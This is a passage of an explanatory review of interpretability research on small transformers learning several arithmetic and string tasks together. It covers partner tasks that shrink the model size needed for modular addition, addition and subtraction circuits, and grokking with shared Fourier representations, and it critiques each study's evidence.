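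Training on more operations together can further reduce the model size needed to learn them. In the first version, with n = 26 and no multiplication, models trained on ADD alone needed at least twice as many parameters as models trained on any mixture that included it. Models needed fewer parameters for mixtures of three operations than for pairs, and fewer still for all four.

Both and colleagues report a pattern in which easy tasks help hard ones, but two hard tasks don't help each other. NADD is hard despite closely resembling ADD, and PROD is consistently hard when n is prime. A model may still be able to learn two tasks together when pairing them doesn't reduce the model size needed. For example, the fixed-size transformer described earlier learns both addition and multiplication at the prime modulus 97.

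They also tried permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects, combined by applying one after another. One figure shows that joint training cut the required model size by a factor of 5 to 6, but another puts the two transitions at about 1,100 and 1,900 parameters, a factor of only 1.7. The permutation experiments are therefore stronger evidence that joint training reduces the required size than of how much it does so.

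MAX is a better partner for addition than NADD, which is a near-copy of addition. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), by contrast, the more similar partner helped more. That paper tested whether a transformer trained to add numbers with their digits reversed could handle longer numbers than it had seen in training. Practice at adding without carrying helped more than practice at producing only the carries, and having both partners helped most. But adding without carrying is one part of the full task, whereas NADD is a whole task of similar difficulty.

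A theory by Nguyen, Huang and colleagues, in *Why is A+B Better Than B?* (2026), considers both similarity and difficulty. It treats two tasks as routes through the same network of steps. The partner task helps most when neither task alone gives practice at every step of the target but the two together do. The criteria for choosing a partner include shared sub-skills and whether the model can already solve some of the partner task. NADD shares sub-skills with ADD, but the model seems unable to solve any of NADD beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on other tasks and larger models, so this reading of NADD is a guess.

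### What addition could take from its partners

Both and colleagues propose that the partner task changes how the model represents numbers. In an untrained model, the tokens for 6, 7 and 8 are unrelated symbols. Solving MAX, MIN and MED efficiently requires information about which number is larger, so training on them should arrange the embeddings in order. The model may then use this order to find a compact way to add. A model trained only on addition may memorise the table first, after which training gives it little pressure to find another method.

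For PROD, the useful property is divisibility. If n = 42 = 2 × 3 × 7, the remainders of a number after division by 2, 3 and 7 identify it uniquely among the numbers from 0 to 41, and addition and multiplication modulo 42 can work on each remainder separately. For 17 and 10, the remainders are (1, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Multiplying them position by position gives (0, 2, 2), which identifies 2, the remainder of 17 × 10 = 170 after division by 42. Adding them gives (1, 0, 6), which identifies 27. A full table for either operation has 42² = 1,764 entries, but tables for the three remainders have only 4 + 9 + 49 = 62 in total. These counts exaggerate the saving because the model still has to find the remainders and recombine them, but they show why the same features could reduce the model size needed for both tasks.

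A prime such as 43 has no smaller factors except 1, so this shortcut doesn't exist. Multiplication modulo 43 has a regular structure, but it puts the numbers in an order that is useless for addition. This fits the failure of ADD with PROD at prime moduli well. It doesn't explain why MAX helps PROD there, since knowing which of two numbers is larger is no obvious help in multiplying them modulo a prime.

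### Evidence from the embeddings

The embeddings partly support this. For each model, Both and colleagues calculated how strongly the vectors for each pair of numbers correlate. They then averaged the results over all models that had learned the task and applied PCA to the average. This let them combine models of different widths. In models trained on MAX, MIN or MED, the first component put the numbers in order. Mixtures that included ADD also had components that separated odd numbers from even ones. In models trained only on ADD, the components looked random.

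A more specific check at n = 42, 43 and 45 measured how well the embeddings grouped numbers with the same remainder after division by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Strong groups appeared mainly for divisors that are factors of n, which were 2, 3 and 6 at n = 42 and 3 and 5 at n = 45. No strong groups appeared at n = 43. Models trained on ADD and PROD together grouped the numbers strongly only where models trained on PROD alone did too, which suggests that the grouping comes from learning multiplication. The check didn't include division by 7, so it is unclear whether the models at n = 42 use the complete shortcut.

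The evidence that addition-only models treat numbers as arbitrary symbols is weaker, because averaging can hide a regular embedding. Networks trained on modular addition often place the numbers around a circle. Suppose every addition-only model does this but steps around the circle at a different rate k, so that the correlation between numbers a and b is

cos(2πk(a − b)/n)

At n = 43, the average of this over all 21 distinct rates is −1/42 for every pair of different numbers, so the average would not show that each model is perfectly regular. (This calculation is not in the paper.) However, one appendix plot shows a rough split between odd and even numbers in addition-only models. The parity pattern in the joint models is better supported, because Both and colleagues also saw it clearly in individual models.

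How the joint models use parity, if they do, remains an open question, as Both and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning addition after the easy tasks

A better test of the proposal is to teach the easy tasks first and then remove them. Both and colleagues trained a model of width 48, too small to learn ADD from scratch, on MAX and MED until it performed well on the two tasks. Over the next 1,000 steps they raised the share of ADD in the training data from zero to 100%, without combining ADD with the other operations in one expression. The model began to learn ADD at once and reached high accuracy, while a model of the same size trained only on ADD failed. Models of width 24 also succeeded, with about a seventh of the parameters a model needs to learn ADD alone. In a similar experiment, a model trained on ADD and PROD and then switched to ADD alone reached nearly perfect accuracy, while a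 model of the same size trained only on ADD stayed at about 15%.

As MAX and MED disappeared from the data, the model forgot them, but its embeddings kept their number-like structure. Earlier training on these tasks had therefore given the model a good starting point for learning addition. This reduced the required size by as much as the best joint training did, even though the finished model can only add and has no second task to share anything with.

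This makes the embedding explanation more plausible but doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings. The pretrained model also kept its attention and MLP weights, which had already learned to find the innermost brackets and copy the rest of the expression, and it had more training in total. A more direct test would copy only the embeddings into a new network, freeze them and train the rest on ADD.

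### A scrambled addition table

The benefit might have come entirely from learning to handle brackets, since every operation uses the same format. To test whether the numbers themselves matter, Both and colleagues replaced the addition table with a scrambled one. A + B and B + A still had the same answer, but the answers otherwise followed no rule.

At n = 10, the smallest model that learned the scrambled table alone was slightly smaller than the smallest that learned ordinary addition alone. Since the scrambled table has to be memorised, this is good evidence that models trained only on addition gain little from addition's regularity.

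Training with MAX and MED made the scrambled table harder to learn, so practice with brackets is probably not the only benefit these tasks provide. The embedding explanation predicts this result, because MAX and MED lead the model to arrange its number embeddings in an order that doesn't help with an arbitrary table.

It is unclear how badly the joint models failed. The main text states an accuracy of about 60%, but one of its figures and the appendix both show about 20%. The appendix result covers only the scrambled questions, at n = 26, where random guessing would score about 4%. An average that included MAX and MED questions would be higher and might account for the 60%, but Both and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 20% is right, it was the best result across a range of model sizes, which suggests that the tasks conflict during training and that too little capacity is not the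 main problem.

Scrambling the addition table removes more than the order of the numbers, though, because ordinary addition gives the same result for three numbers whichever two the model adds first, and a random table almost certainly doesn't. A more targeted control would keep ordinary addition and scramble the order that MAX and MED use.

### What a smaller threshold proves

The joint models might have succeeded only because they saw more data. Both et al. checked this with single lists of three numbers and no nesting. Models trained on 900 ADD examples got about 50% of unseen sums right when training could stop early. Models trained on ADD, MAX and MED for the same 900 triplets, or 2,700 examples in total, got all of them right. In a stricter test, the joint models had only 900 examples in total, 300 of them ADD, and reached 50% accuracy at a tenth of the size the addition-only models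 needed. The comparison is imperfect because the addition-only models went on to reach about 80%, but a shortage of ADD examples clearly isn't why they needed to be larger.

Early stopping could also have inflated the threshold for ADD. In some experiments, Both and colleagues ended a run when the training loss had barely changed over ten consecutive checks. Addition-only models have long plateaus in their loss, so this rule may have stopped some of them just before they learned. With 50,000 steps and no early stopping, the models trained on single lists did eventually learn, but ADD alone still needed many more parameters than the mixture.

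Joint training seems to shorten such plateaus. In one run, a joint model slightly larger than ADD needs alone learned MAX first, then MED, then ADD, and its accuracy on ADD rose after about half as many steps as in the addition-only model. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) reports the same effect in models that have to work out a rule from examples in their input. Across hundreds of combinations, training on several such tasks together usually shortened the plateau, though some tasks didn't help each other.

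The learning transition depends on what training can find, so a partner task that makes training easier can lower the transition even when the finished model uses separate parts for the two tasks. Extra parameters may be useful mainly because they help training find a solution. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) demonstrates this with an MLP of 100 neurons trained to compute the parity of 5 of its 50 inputs. After training, the experimenters kept only the five neurons with the largest weights, reset them to their original starting values and trained them again. These five learned the task quickly, while most random sets of five did not. Five neurons were therefore enough to learn the task, but the network had to be much larger to be likely to include five with suitable starting values.

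Ten-digit addition gives an idea of how large the gap can be between the smallest transformer that learns a task and the smallest that can perform it. Papailiopoulos maintains a public leaderboard of the smallest transformers that add ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It began with models of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, trained by two AI coding agents. By 2026, other entrants had trained a model with 62 parameters, and someone had set the weights of another by hand, using only 10. The ratio of 62 to 10 doesn't reflect only how hard the solution is to find, because the designs differ and the rules count shared weights once. Still, the size at which training succeeded fell about a hundredfold on the same task.

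Better training examples for a single task can have the same effect as adding a second task. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), a self-published report, describes a trained model with 57 parameters. Earlier 75-parameter models in the project learned addition from only about one random seed in ten. Zarechnev then added many more sums with long chains of carries, which are rare in random data, and phased them out on a fixed schedule. With this change, 74-parameter models learned addition from all three seeds. Three seeds are few, but the improvement is large, and sharing between tasks can't explain it because the models were trained on only one task.

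The reductions in model size that Both and colleagues found are good evidence that a partner task can lead training to a more compact solution, and the scrambled table result suggests that the partner has to favour the right kind of representation. To show that tasks reuse parts of the trained model, one would have to examine its internals. Both and colleagues compared models of width 128 that had learned either ADD alone or ADD with MAX and MED. On addition, the MLP block in the last layer contributed less in the joint model (by 0.34 standard deviations) and the attention head slightly more (by 0.18). In the examples they plotted, the joint model's head attended to the numbers being added, while the addition-only model's head attended mostly to brackets. These differences suggest that the two models add in different ways, but they don't establish that addition uses any part that also computes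 a maximum or a median. Activation patching between ADD and MAX expressions would test this more directly.

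## Addition and subtraction in one transformer

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, examined the internal workings of small transformers that add and subtract whole numbers. They trained 46 models on numbers of 5 to 15 digits: 16 learned only addition, 7 only subtraction and 23 both. Each digit is a separate token, and the model writes its answer from left to right. There are 10 billion possible addition questions with two five-digit numbers, and training uses only a few million questions, so a model can't succeed by memorising answers.

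### A carry with three values

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez had explained a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers in two steps. For the digits Dₙ and D′ₙ in column n (column 0 holds the units), it works out

digit sum = (Dₙ + D′ₙ) mod 10

carry = 1 if Dₙ + D′ₙ ≥ 10, otherwise 0

and then adds the carry from the column on the right. This fails when a column sums to exactly 9, because that column carries only if it receives a carry itself. The one-layer model could handle a short chain of this kind but not a long one, and it got about 1.3% of questions wrong. A second model, with a different seed, optimiser and answer format, had the same weakness.

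Two layers with three heads each were the smallest design that fixed the problem. According to Quirke and colleagues, these models give each column one of three carry values:

tₙ = 1 if Dₙ + D′ₙ ≥ 10 (certain carry)

tₙ = ? if Dₙ + D′ₙ = 9 (uncertain)

tₙ = 0 if Dₙ + D′ₙ ≤ 8 (no carry)

An uncertain column takes the value of the column to its right, and an uncertain units column doesn't carry, since nothing can come into it. The sum 45217 + 54785 = 100002 needs the longest possible chain:

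| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 + 5 | 5 + 4 | 2 + 7 | 1 + 8 | 7 + 5 |
| Digit sum | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Carry at first | ? | ? | ? | ? | 1 |
| Carry once settled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The 1 at the front is the carry out of the ten-thousands column. The model has to write this digit first, although it depends on the last digit of the question. If the second number ended in 2 instead of 5, the answer would be 099999, and every digit would be different.

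The five-digit model that Quirke and colleagues mapped in detail does most of its computation before it starts writing the answer. As it reads the second number from left to right, it marks first the hundreds column and then the tens column as uncertain to carry. The final 5 completes the units column, which does carry, and this determines whether the tens column carries too. At the equals sign, the model takes the carry through the remaining three columns and writes the first digit, 1. For each later digit, it combines a digit sum with a carry.

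Only one column in ten sums to 9, so a carry from the units column passes through four such columns in about 45 of a million random questions (0.45 × 0.1⁴). Quirke and colleagues therefore added more examples with long carries to the training data, as Zarechnev did with much smaller models.

Quirke and colleagues tested the proposed algorithm mainly by ablation. For example, they removed the head that should work out the carry from the tens column when the model reads the last digit of the question. This damaged the first four digits of the answer and left the last two intact, as expected, because only the first four depend on that carry. PCA also showed three distinct groups of outputs in several heads that should hold a three-valued carry, though some heads' outputs fit a two-valued carry equally well. The evidence is weaker for the MLP blocks, for which the team had no comparable tool.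 They also ran the algorithm as an ordinary program on a million sums without an error, which shows that the algorithm is correct but not that the model uses it.

The same sub-tasks appeared in all fifteen two-layer addition models. Fourteen of the models made at most 10 errors per million questions, and the fifteenth, which added 14-digit numbers, made 199.

### Borrows and the sign

Subtraction has a matching rule. If the first number is larger, a column certainly borrows when Dₙ < D′ₙ, doesn't borrow when Dₙ > D′ₙ, and is uncertain when the digits are equal. In 50003 − 20007 = 29996, the units column borrows because 3 is less than 7. The three columns of zeros are uncertain, so they pass the borrow on and each becomes a 9. The borrow then reduces the leading digit from 5 − 2 = 3 to 2.

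If the second number in a subtraction is larger, the model has to write a minus sign and subtract the first number from the second, which reverses the borrow rule. A joint model therefore handles three kinds of question. Before any carry or borrow, the digits 3 and 7 give 0 in addition, 6 in subtraction with a positive answer and 4 in subtraction with a negative answer.

The question contains the operation, but the model has to work out the answer's sign before it writes anything else. In subtraction, the sign depends on the leftmost column with unequal digits. Quirke and colleagues found that the joint models work out the sign from the three-valued borrows, a separate comparison of the digits, or a mixture of the two. Disrupting the comparison flipped the answer's sign. A joint model can also start guessing the sign from the first digit, since a number that begins with 8 or 9 is probably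 the larger one. When this guess is wrong, it works against the correct answer.

### Starting from an addition model

Nine of the joint models started from random weights. The other 14 started from a trained addition model, whose weights Quirke and colleagues copied into the first two layers and the first three heads of each layer. They then trained these models on 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

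In February 2025 they wrote that starting this way could make subtraction more accurate than training from scratch. The results in their revised paper don't show a consistent benefit:

| Digits | Subtraction errors per million, from scratch | Subtraction errors per million, from addition weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 52 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 to 5 (six models) |
| 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 1,196 |
| 9 | 33 | 4 |
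| 10 | 295 | 7 |
| 11 | 13 | 1,120 |

Each figure comes from a single run, except for the six models in one cell. The paired models often differ in seed, training length or number of heads. At 11 digits, the model that started from addition weights also got 11,066 additions per million wrong, while the one trained from scratch got none wrong.

It is also unclear whether learning addition helps with subtraction, because there are few runs and results vary widely between seeds. Five of the seven subtraction-only models made hundreds or thousands of errors per million, far more than most joint models. But the subtraction-only models have two layers and three heads, whereas the joint models trained from scratch have three layers and four heads. The fairest comparison is at six digits, where one joint model that started from addition weights also has two layers and three heads. It made 5 subtraction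 errors per million, while two subtraction-only models of the same design, trained equally long from different seeds, made 2 and 3,889.

Quirke and colleagues also restored the inserted addition weights every 100 training steps to limit how much they changed. When they restored only the attention heads, a six-digit model made 3 addition errors and 8 subtraction errors per million, slightly more than the six unrestored models. When they restored the MLP blocks as well, another model made 17 addition errors and 3,120 subtraction errors per million. This suggests that subtraction can use an addition model's heads almost unchanged but needs different MLP blocks. However, the second model also had one fewer head per layer, and there was only one run of each kind.

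### Which nodes do the same job

Quirke and colleagues define a node as an attention head or MLP block at one token position, so a head that matters at six positions counts as six nodes. They ablated nodes one at a time to see which kinds of question each one mattered for. One joint model used 96 nodes, 48 of them inserted from an addition model. Of the inserted nodes, 42 mattered for addition, 40 for subtraction with a positive answer and 29 for subtraction with a negative answer.

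At least 34 of the 48 nodes must therefore serve both addition and positive-answer subtraction. That minimum is close to chance, since two random sets of 42 and 40 nodes would have 35 in common on average. But positive-answer subtraction used 83% of the inserted nodes and only 63% of the others, so training did reuse the old addition nodes for the new task. None of the 46 models started from weights trained on an unrelated task, so we don't know how much of this reuse depends on the similarity between addition and subtraction.

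These counts only establish overlap. To judge whether there is reuse, one has to look at what each kind of node does.

**Digit results.** In a six-digit joint model, the same heads help produce the digit sum and both kinds of digit difference. Quirke and colleagues think this sharing is easy to learn because each operation turns a pair of digits into a single digit. But the operations give different results for the same pair, such as 3 and 7, so they can't all use one lookup table. They can share the fetching of the two digits, which is probably reuse and would explain why restoring the heads did little harm. The later step that turns the digits into a result seems to be only overlap.

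**Carries and borrows.** Some nodes classify a column for both operations, but the classifications don't match. For 4 and 5, the carry is uncertain and the borrow is certain; for 5 and 5, the reverse is true. In a later analysis of the joint models, Quirke and colleagues found that carries and borrows lie along nearly perpendicular directions. The two operations therefore share some nodes but don't use a common signal for carries and borrows. This doesn't show that training pushed the directions apart, because random directions in a wide network are also nearly perpendicular.

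Comparing two digits to see which is larger determines the borrow when the answer is positive, the borrow in the reversed subtraction when the answer is negative, and the sign of the answer. If one node supplies all three, the model reuses it, but only between the two kinds of subtraction.

Some heads attend to the plus or minus in the question and to the sign at the start of the answer. They have the same function for every kind of question, but a model that only adds wouldn't need them.

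The best evidence for reuse comes from the last layer, where the later analysis found parts that both operations use to combine a digit result with a carry or borrow. The inputs to these parts differ between addition and subtraction.

Quirke and colleagues originally proposed that a shared node outputs all three possible results and that an MLP block then selects one. They later tested whether a simple signal switches the model between adding and subtracting, and found instead that the selection is spread over many directions.

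### Keeping only the mapped nodes

Quirke and colleagues tested whether the mapped nodes are enough by disabling all the others. Accuracy on addition was still 0.89 in a six-digit joint model and 0.92 in an eight-digit one, but it was zero when they kept random sets of nodes instead. This is strong evidence that the map captures most of what is needed for addition.

Subtraction held up far less well than addition. Quirke and colleagues trace the gap to about ten last-layer heads that their map had missed. These heads deliver the borrow, and they are redundant, so disabling any one does little damage. When the team restored the whole group, subtraction recovered.

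The missing heads also make the node counts less reliable. If ablating nodes one at a time tends to miss those that deliver borrows, subtraction's circuit is larger than it appears, and the two operations may share a smaller fraction of their nodes than the counts suggest.

### Circuits for ten string operations

Mondorf and colleagues, whose compiled programs came up earlier, also studied a larger trained model with 58 million parameters. It performs ten operations on strings, such as copying, reversing, swapping the first and last symbols, and shifting the first symbol to the end. Instead of ablating parts one at a time, they searched for a whole circuit for each operation by minimising

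difference from the full model's output + λ · (number of neurons kept)

Neurons outside the circuit stay fixed at their average values for that operation, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits.

Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42. Two random circuits that each keep 20% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.11. This baseline is easy to beat, though, because the search kept far more neurons in some parts of the network than in others, whatever the operation.

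Mondorf and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other operations. If the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlap heavily because they use the same computation, a circuit for one should work at least partly on the others. The reverse circuit got 96% of reversals right but only 1% of swaps and no shifts, and the shift circuit got no reversals or swaps right. The swap circuit did best, getting 27% of reversals right. But the circuit for repeating a string twice got 90% of plain copies right, and the one for echo, which copies a string and doubles its last symbol, got 83%. The copy circuit is the smallest and lies largely inside the others, so copying is the better candidate for reuse.

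Mondorf and colleagues also measured faithfulness, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swapping when they averaged over the whole output. But a swap leaves most of a long string unchanged, so a circuit that only copies gets most symbols right. At the positions where copying and swapping give different answers, the circuit scored 0.01.

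A circuit may score low on another operation even if it contains the right neurons. When the copy circuit runs on a swap question, all neurons outside it stay at their average values for copying, which may push the model towards copying. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons left out of a circuit also affect its behaviour. When they set those neurons to zero, the search found noticeably different circuits, and the pattern of scores for operations on a single string changed.

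In a final experiment, Mondorf and colleagues merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either. Accuracy on echo was 6% with the repeat circuit alone, zero with the reverse circuit alone, and 78% with the two merged. Merging the swap and reverse circuits raised accuracy on shifting to 33%, from 7% and zero separately. The researchers take these gains as a sign of some modularity. Part of the improvement may come from size, since a merged circuit has more neurons and is therefore closer to the full model, which does echo almost perfectly. Adding an equal number of random neurons to a single circuit would help separate the two explanations.

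Merging two circuits could also destroy an ability that one of them had on its own. The repeat circuit alone got 86% of its questions right, but after it was merged with the swap circuit it got none right, even though all its neurons were still active. The added neurons, or the averages taken from swapping, must have interfered.

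## Several modular operations learned by one transformer

When each number is a single token and the answer is a remainder, a transformer has no digits to carry and can add by a different method. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, looked for similar methods in other operations. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, then trained one network on two or three operations together. These models first memorise their training examples and only much later get new ones right, a delay researchers call grokking.

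### Adding with sines and cosines

For a prime modulus p, the embedding turns a number a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, and it sets how far around the circle each step from one number to the next goes. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for a and b:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

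From these, the output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the sum modulo p, since adding a full turn to an angle doesn't change its cosine. A single frequency separates the right answer poorly from wrong answers. At p = 97 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, while at k = 26 the same answer scores −0.11. The model therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 at all of them.

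A Fourier transform of the embedding measures how strongly it varies at each frequency. Furuta and colleagues found a few strong frequencies in models trained on addition. In models trained on multiplication, all frequencies were about equally strong, which suggested that these models used a different, more complicated method.

Two years later, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the numbers had been in the wrong order for this analysis. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then they repeat. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Each exponent is the number's discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms modulo p − 1. Zero has no logarithm, so it needs separate treatment. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) had already replaced numbers with their logarithms to construct an MLP that multiplies.

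Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113, leaving out zero. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding again seemed to use every frequency. When the numbers were ordered by their logarithms, only four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 MLP neurons had more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency. In the usual order, none did. The same structure appeared at ten primes and, at 113, in about 80% of seeds. Nguyen did not ablate the four frequencies, but such a regular pattern is unlikely to be accidental.

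Addition and multiplication could therefore share the step that adds angles, because the two identities above hold for any angles. They would still need different embeddings and output layers, which may be why Both and colleagues found no saving in model size when they paired the two operations at prime moduli.

### Freezing part of a trained model

Furuta and colleagues tested this kind of sharing by moving parts between models. They trained a one-layer model on one operation modulo 97 until it generalised. They then copied either its embeddings or its attention and MLP weights into a new model, froze them, and trained the rest on another operation.

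Embeddings trained on addition helped with subtraction, and vice versa. Embeddings trained on either one hindered multiplication, and those trained on multiplication hindered both. Frozen random embeddings worked for all three operations, so embeddings trained on addition were worse for multiplication than random ones. Random embeddings keep all 97 numbers distinct in many directions. Embeddings trained on addition probably keep little beyond a few frequencies, and it is hard to recover the logarithms from those.

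By contrast, the attention and MLP weights from addition helped a new model learn multiplication from few examples, and those from multiplication did the same for addition. One would expect this if both operations add angles and differ mainly in how they label the numbers.

Attention and MLP weights from a subtraction model did not help a new model learn any of the three operations, including subtraction. A failed transfer therefore isn't good evidence that two operations use different algorithms. Successful transfers are more informative, although a comparison with frozen random attention and MLP weights would show how much of the benefit comes from the earlier training.

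A successful transfer also shows only that one set of weights can serve two operations, not that joint training will find such a set. When Furuta and colleagues trained addition, subtraction and multiplication together, using a token for the operation and a single output layer, training on 30% of the possible pairs was not enough, although it had been for each operation alone. Multiplication improved most slowly, which they attribute to a conflict between the different Fourier representations.

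Other mixtures helped. A model trained only on a² + ab + b² got 34% of unseen questions right when trained on 30% of the pairs, and it needed 80% to learn the task. Adding a² + b² and (a + b)² to its training helped it generalise. These two tasks are unusually well suited to helping, because a² + ab + b² is half their sum. A model could compute both of those answers and average them, though nobody has checked whether it does.

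### Grokking times with separate output layers

Xu's February 2026 experiments use the same operations, modulus and share of training pairs as *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, again with separate output layers and no task token. The two shared layers each have four attention heads and use vectors of width 128. One version learns only addition and multiplication, and the other also learns x² + y².

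Xu varied the weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions with small weights, and ran each setting with three seeds. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the step at which the two-task models first reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs.

| Weight decay | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 ± 2,620 | 13,133 ± 2,748 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 ± 685 | 16,200 ± 712 |
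| 0.3 | 28,467 ± 1,586 | 28,267 ± 1,190 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 ± 1,307 | 45,067 ± 1,184 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 ± 3,172 | 98,833 ± 2,001 |
| 0 | never | never |

Xu concludes that multiplication consistently comes first. The two-task runs support this only weakly, because the average leads of 67 to 200 steps are about as long as the 100 or 200 steps between saved checkpoints. The paper's text also conflicts with its table. In the text, multiplication leads by 100 to 400 steps in every run except one at weight decay 0.1, where addition leads by 100. In the table, however, addition leads by an average of 866 steps at 0.1, and multiplication's average lead over the three runs at 0.5 is 67 steps, less than the smallest lead given in the text. The exception in the text matches one of the three-task runs, so Xu may have mixed up the two sets of results.

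The three-task runs support the claim better. Of the 15 runs with some weight decay, multiplication reached 90% before addition in 12, at the same step in two, and 100 steps later in one. At weight decay 1.0, its lead ranged from 1,600 to 12,600 steps. Xu's full order, with x² + y² between multiplication and addition, held in only six of the 15 runs.

Xu suggests that x² + y² follows multiplication because the two share multiplicative structure. Multiplication can also be learned faster than addition without joint training. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that a transformer trained only on multiplication modulo 97, without zero, needed about 0.69 times as many steps as one trained only on addition. In Xu's single-task runs, however, addition and multiplication were learned about equally fast, and x² + y² was learned fastest. Together with the slow learning of multiplication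 in Furuta and colleagues' mixture, these results suggest that the order depends on the experiment's design and the other tasks.

The delay from joint training itself is a much larger effect, and it is the best sign of competition in Xu's results. At weight decay 1.0, models trained on addition alone took 2,500 to 3,100 steps, those trained on multiplication alone took 2,600 to 3,000, and the two-task models took 9,700 to 16,100. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the delay, because every training pair comes with both answers.

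The delay could come from conflicting weight updates or a lack of capacity. Weight decay could also contribute, because a network that holds two solutions may need larger weights. A useful control would give both output layers the addition task but rename the answers for one of them. The shared layers would then have only one problem to solve. If training still took 13,000 steps, the delay would come from something other than the difference between the tasks.

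The two tasks also grok almost together. At weight decay 1.0, the average gap between them is 200 steps, while the timing varies by thousands of steps between seeds. Something in the shared layers seems to delay both tasks until about the same time.

### Gradients and weight decay

At weight decay 1.0, the cosine between the gradients of addition and multiplication was 0.24 to 0.38, so the gradients pointed in partly the same direction. Two gradients of the same task had a cosine of 0.77 to 0.84, below 1 only because they came from different batches. At weight decay 0.5, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.17 to 0.18, which Xu interprets as competition for capacity at the moment of grokking.

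The measurement doesn't fully support this interpretation, since weight updates can conflict even in a network with spare capacity. Even at a cosine similarity of −0.17, a small joint step would raise one task's loss only if the other task's gradient were more than about six times as long.

The runs at the two weight decay settings also differed in their stage of training. At the last checkpoints, the models at 0.5 were in the middle of grokking, as Xu notes, while training at 0.1 had settled. Gradients change a great deal between these stages, so the low values at 0.5 may reflect the stage of training. The same-task cosine was also lower at 0.5, at 0.47 to 0.76. A fair comparison would measure every run at the same points relative to its own grokking time.

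The positive cosines at 1.0 also don't explain why joint training took several times as long at that setting. The tasks may have conflicted earlier in training, or something else may have caused the delay.

### Do the tasks occupy separate subspaces?

Xu argues that the tasks don't interfere because they use different directions in the shared activations. The main evidence is that the weights of the output layers are nearly orthogonal. In the three-task models, the cosine similarity between any two output layers stayed between −0.01 and 0.008.

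An output layer has 128 × 97 = 12,416 weights. Two random lists of that length have a cosine of about 1/√12,416, or 0.009, in size (a calculation not in the paper). The three-task values are therefore what unrelated output layers would have, and are weak evidence that training separated the tasks. For the two-task models, Xu reports only that the cosine stayed below 0.08 in size and approached zero by the end. A value near 0.08 would be about nine times the chance level and would suggest that the layers were related.

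The cosine is also the wrong measure for the claim. It compares the weights for each answer in one output layer with the weights for the same answer in the other. Suppose both layers read from the same plane, but each row of the second is the matching row of the first rotated by 90 degrees within that plane. The cosine between matching rows is then zero, even though the layers share a subspace. A test for separate subspaces would compare the full sets of directions that the two layers can read. If each layer used all 97 of its possible directions, the two would have to share at least 66, because there are only 128 in total. They can be completely separate only if they use far fewer.

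Elsewhere, the paper describes the same result as superposition, with several algorithms in overlapping directions of weight space, but its discussion section attributes the result to "geometric separation rather than superposition". Both descriptions could be true if the tasks used the same weight matrices while their activations stayed separate. The paper doesn't test this.

Xu's evidence for superposition comes from rebuilding the finished model using only the first few main directions in which all its weights had moved during training. Between 5 and 10 directions were enough for 90% accuracy on both tasks in the two-task models, and between 3 and 8 were enough for all three tasks in the larger mixture. But one direction can include changes to every weight in the network, and two separate networks trained side by side could also follow a path with only a few main directions, so this test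 can't distinguish overlapping algorithms from separate ones.

### Frequencies that two tasks have in common

*Four algorithms in one tiny brain* (Yudin, 2026), a personal research note, gives more specific evidence of sharing. Yudin trained a transformer with 4.8 million parameters and one output layer on division, addition, maximum and parity (whether a sum is odd), using the modulus 149. The model learned all four tasks with each of five random seeds. Just before the output, the answers to division formed a ring ordered by their logarithms, while the answers to addition formed a ring in the usual order.

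Addition and parity both used the highest frequency, which roughly alternates between even and odd numbers. Parity grokked at around step 2,800 and addition at around 5,300, and their timings were correlated across seeds. Yudin proposes that addition can't grok until the model's use of the shared direction for parity has stabilized. Training without parity would test this, since addition should grok earlier if the proposal is right.

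Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, claims that computing x² + y² reuses part of the computation for addition. This is plausible because x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy. Xu finds the directions in which the attention weights are changing most, moves the weights slightly along one, and measures how much the activations change for each pair of inputs. A Fourier transform then gives the share of this pattern at each frequency.

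In models trained only on addition, a single frequency, 25 or 26, accounted for up to 40% of the pattern. If all frequencies contributed equally, each would account for about 2%. With training on x² + y² alone, frequency 26 accounted for 9%. In the three-task model, that share rose to 20%, and 26 became the strongest frequency. Xu calls this direct evidence of reuse.

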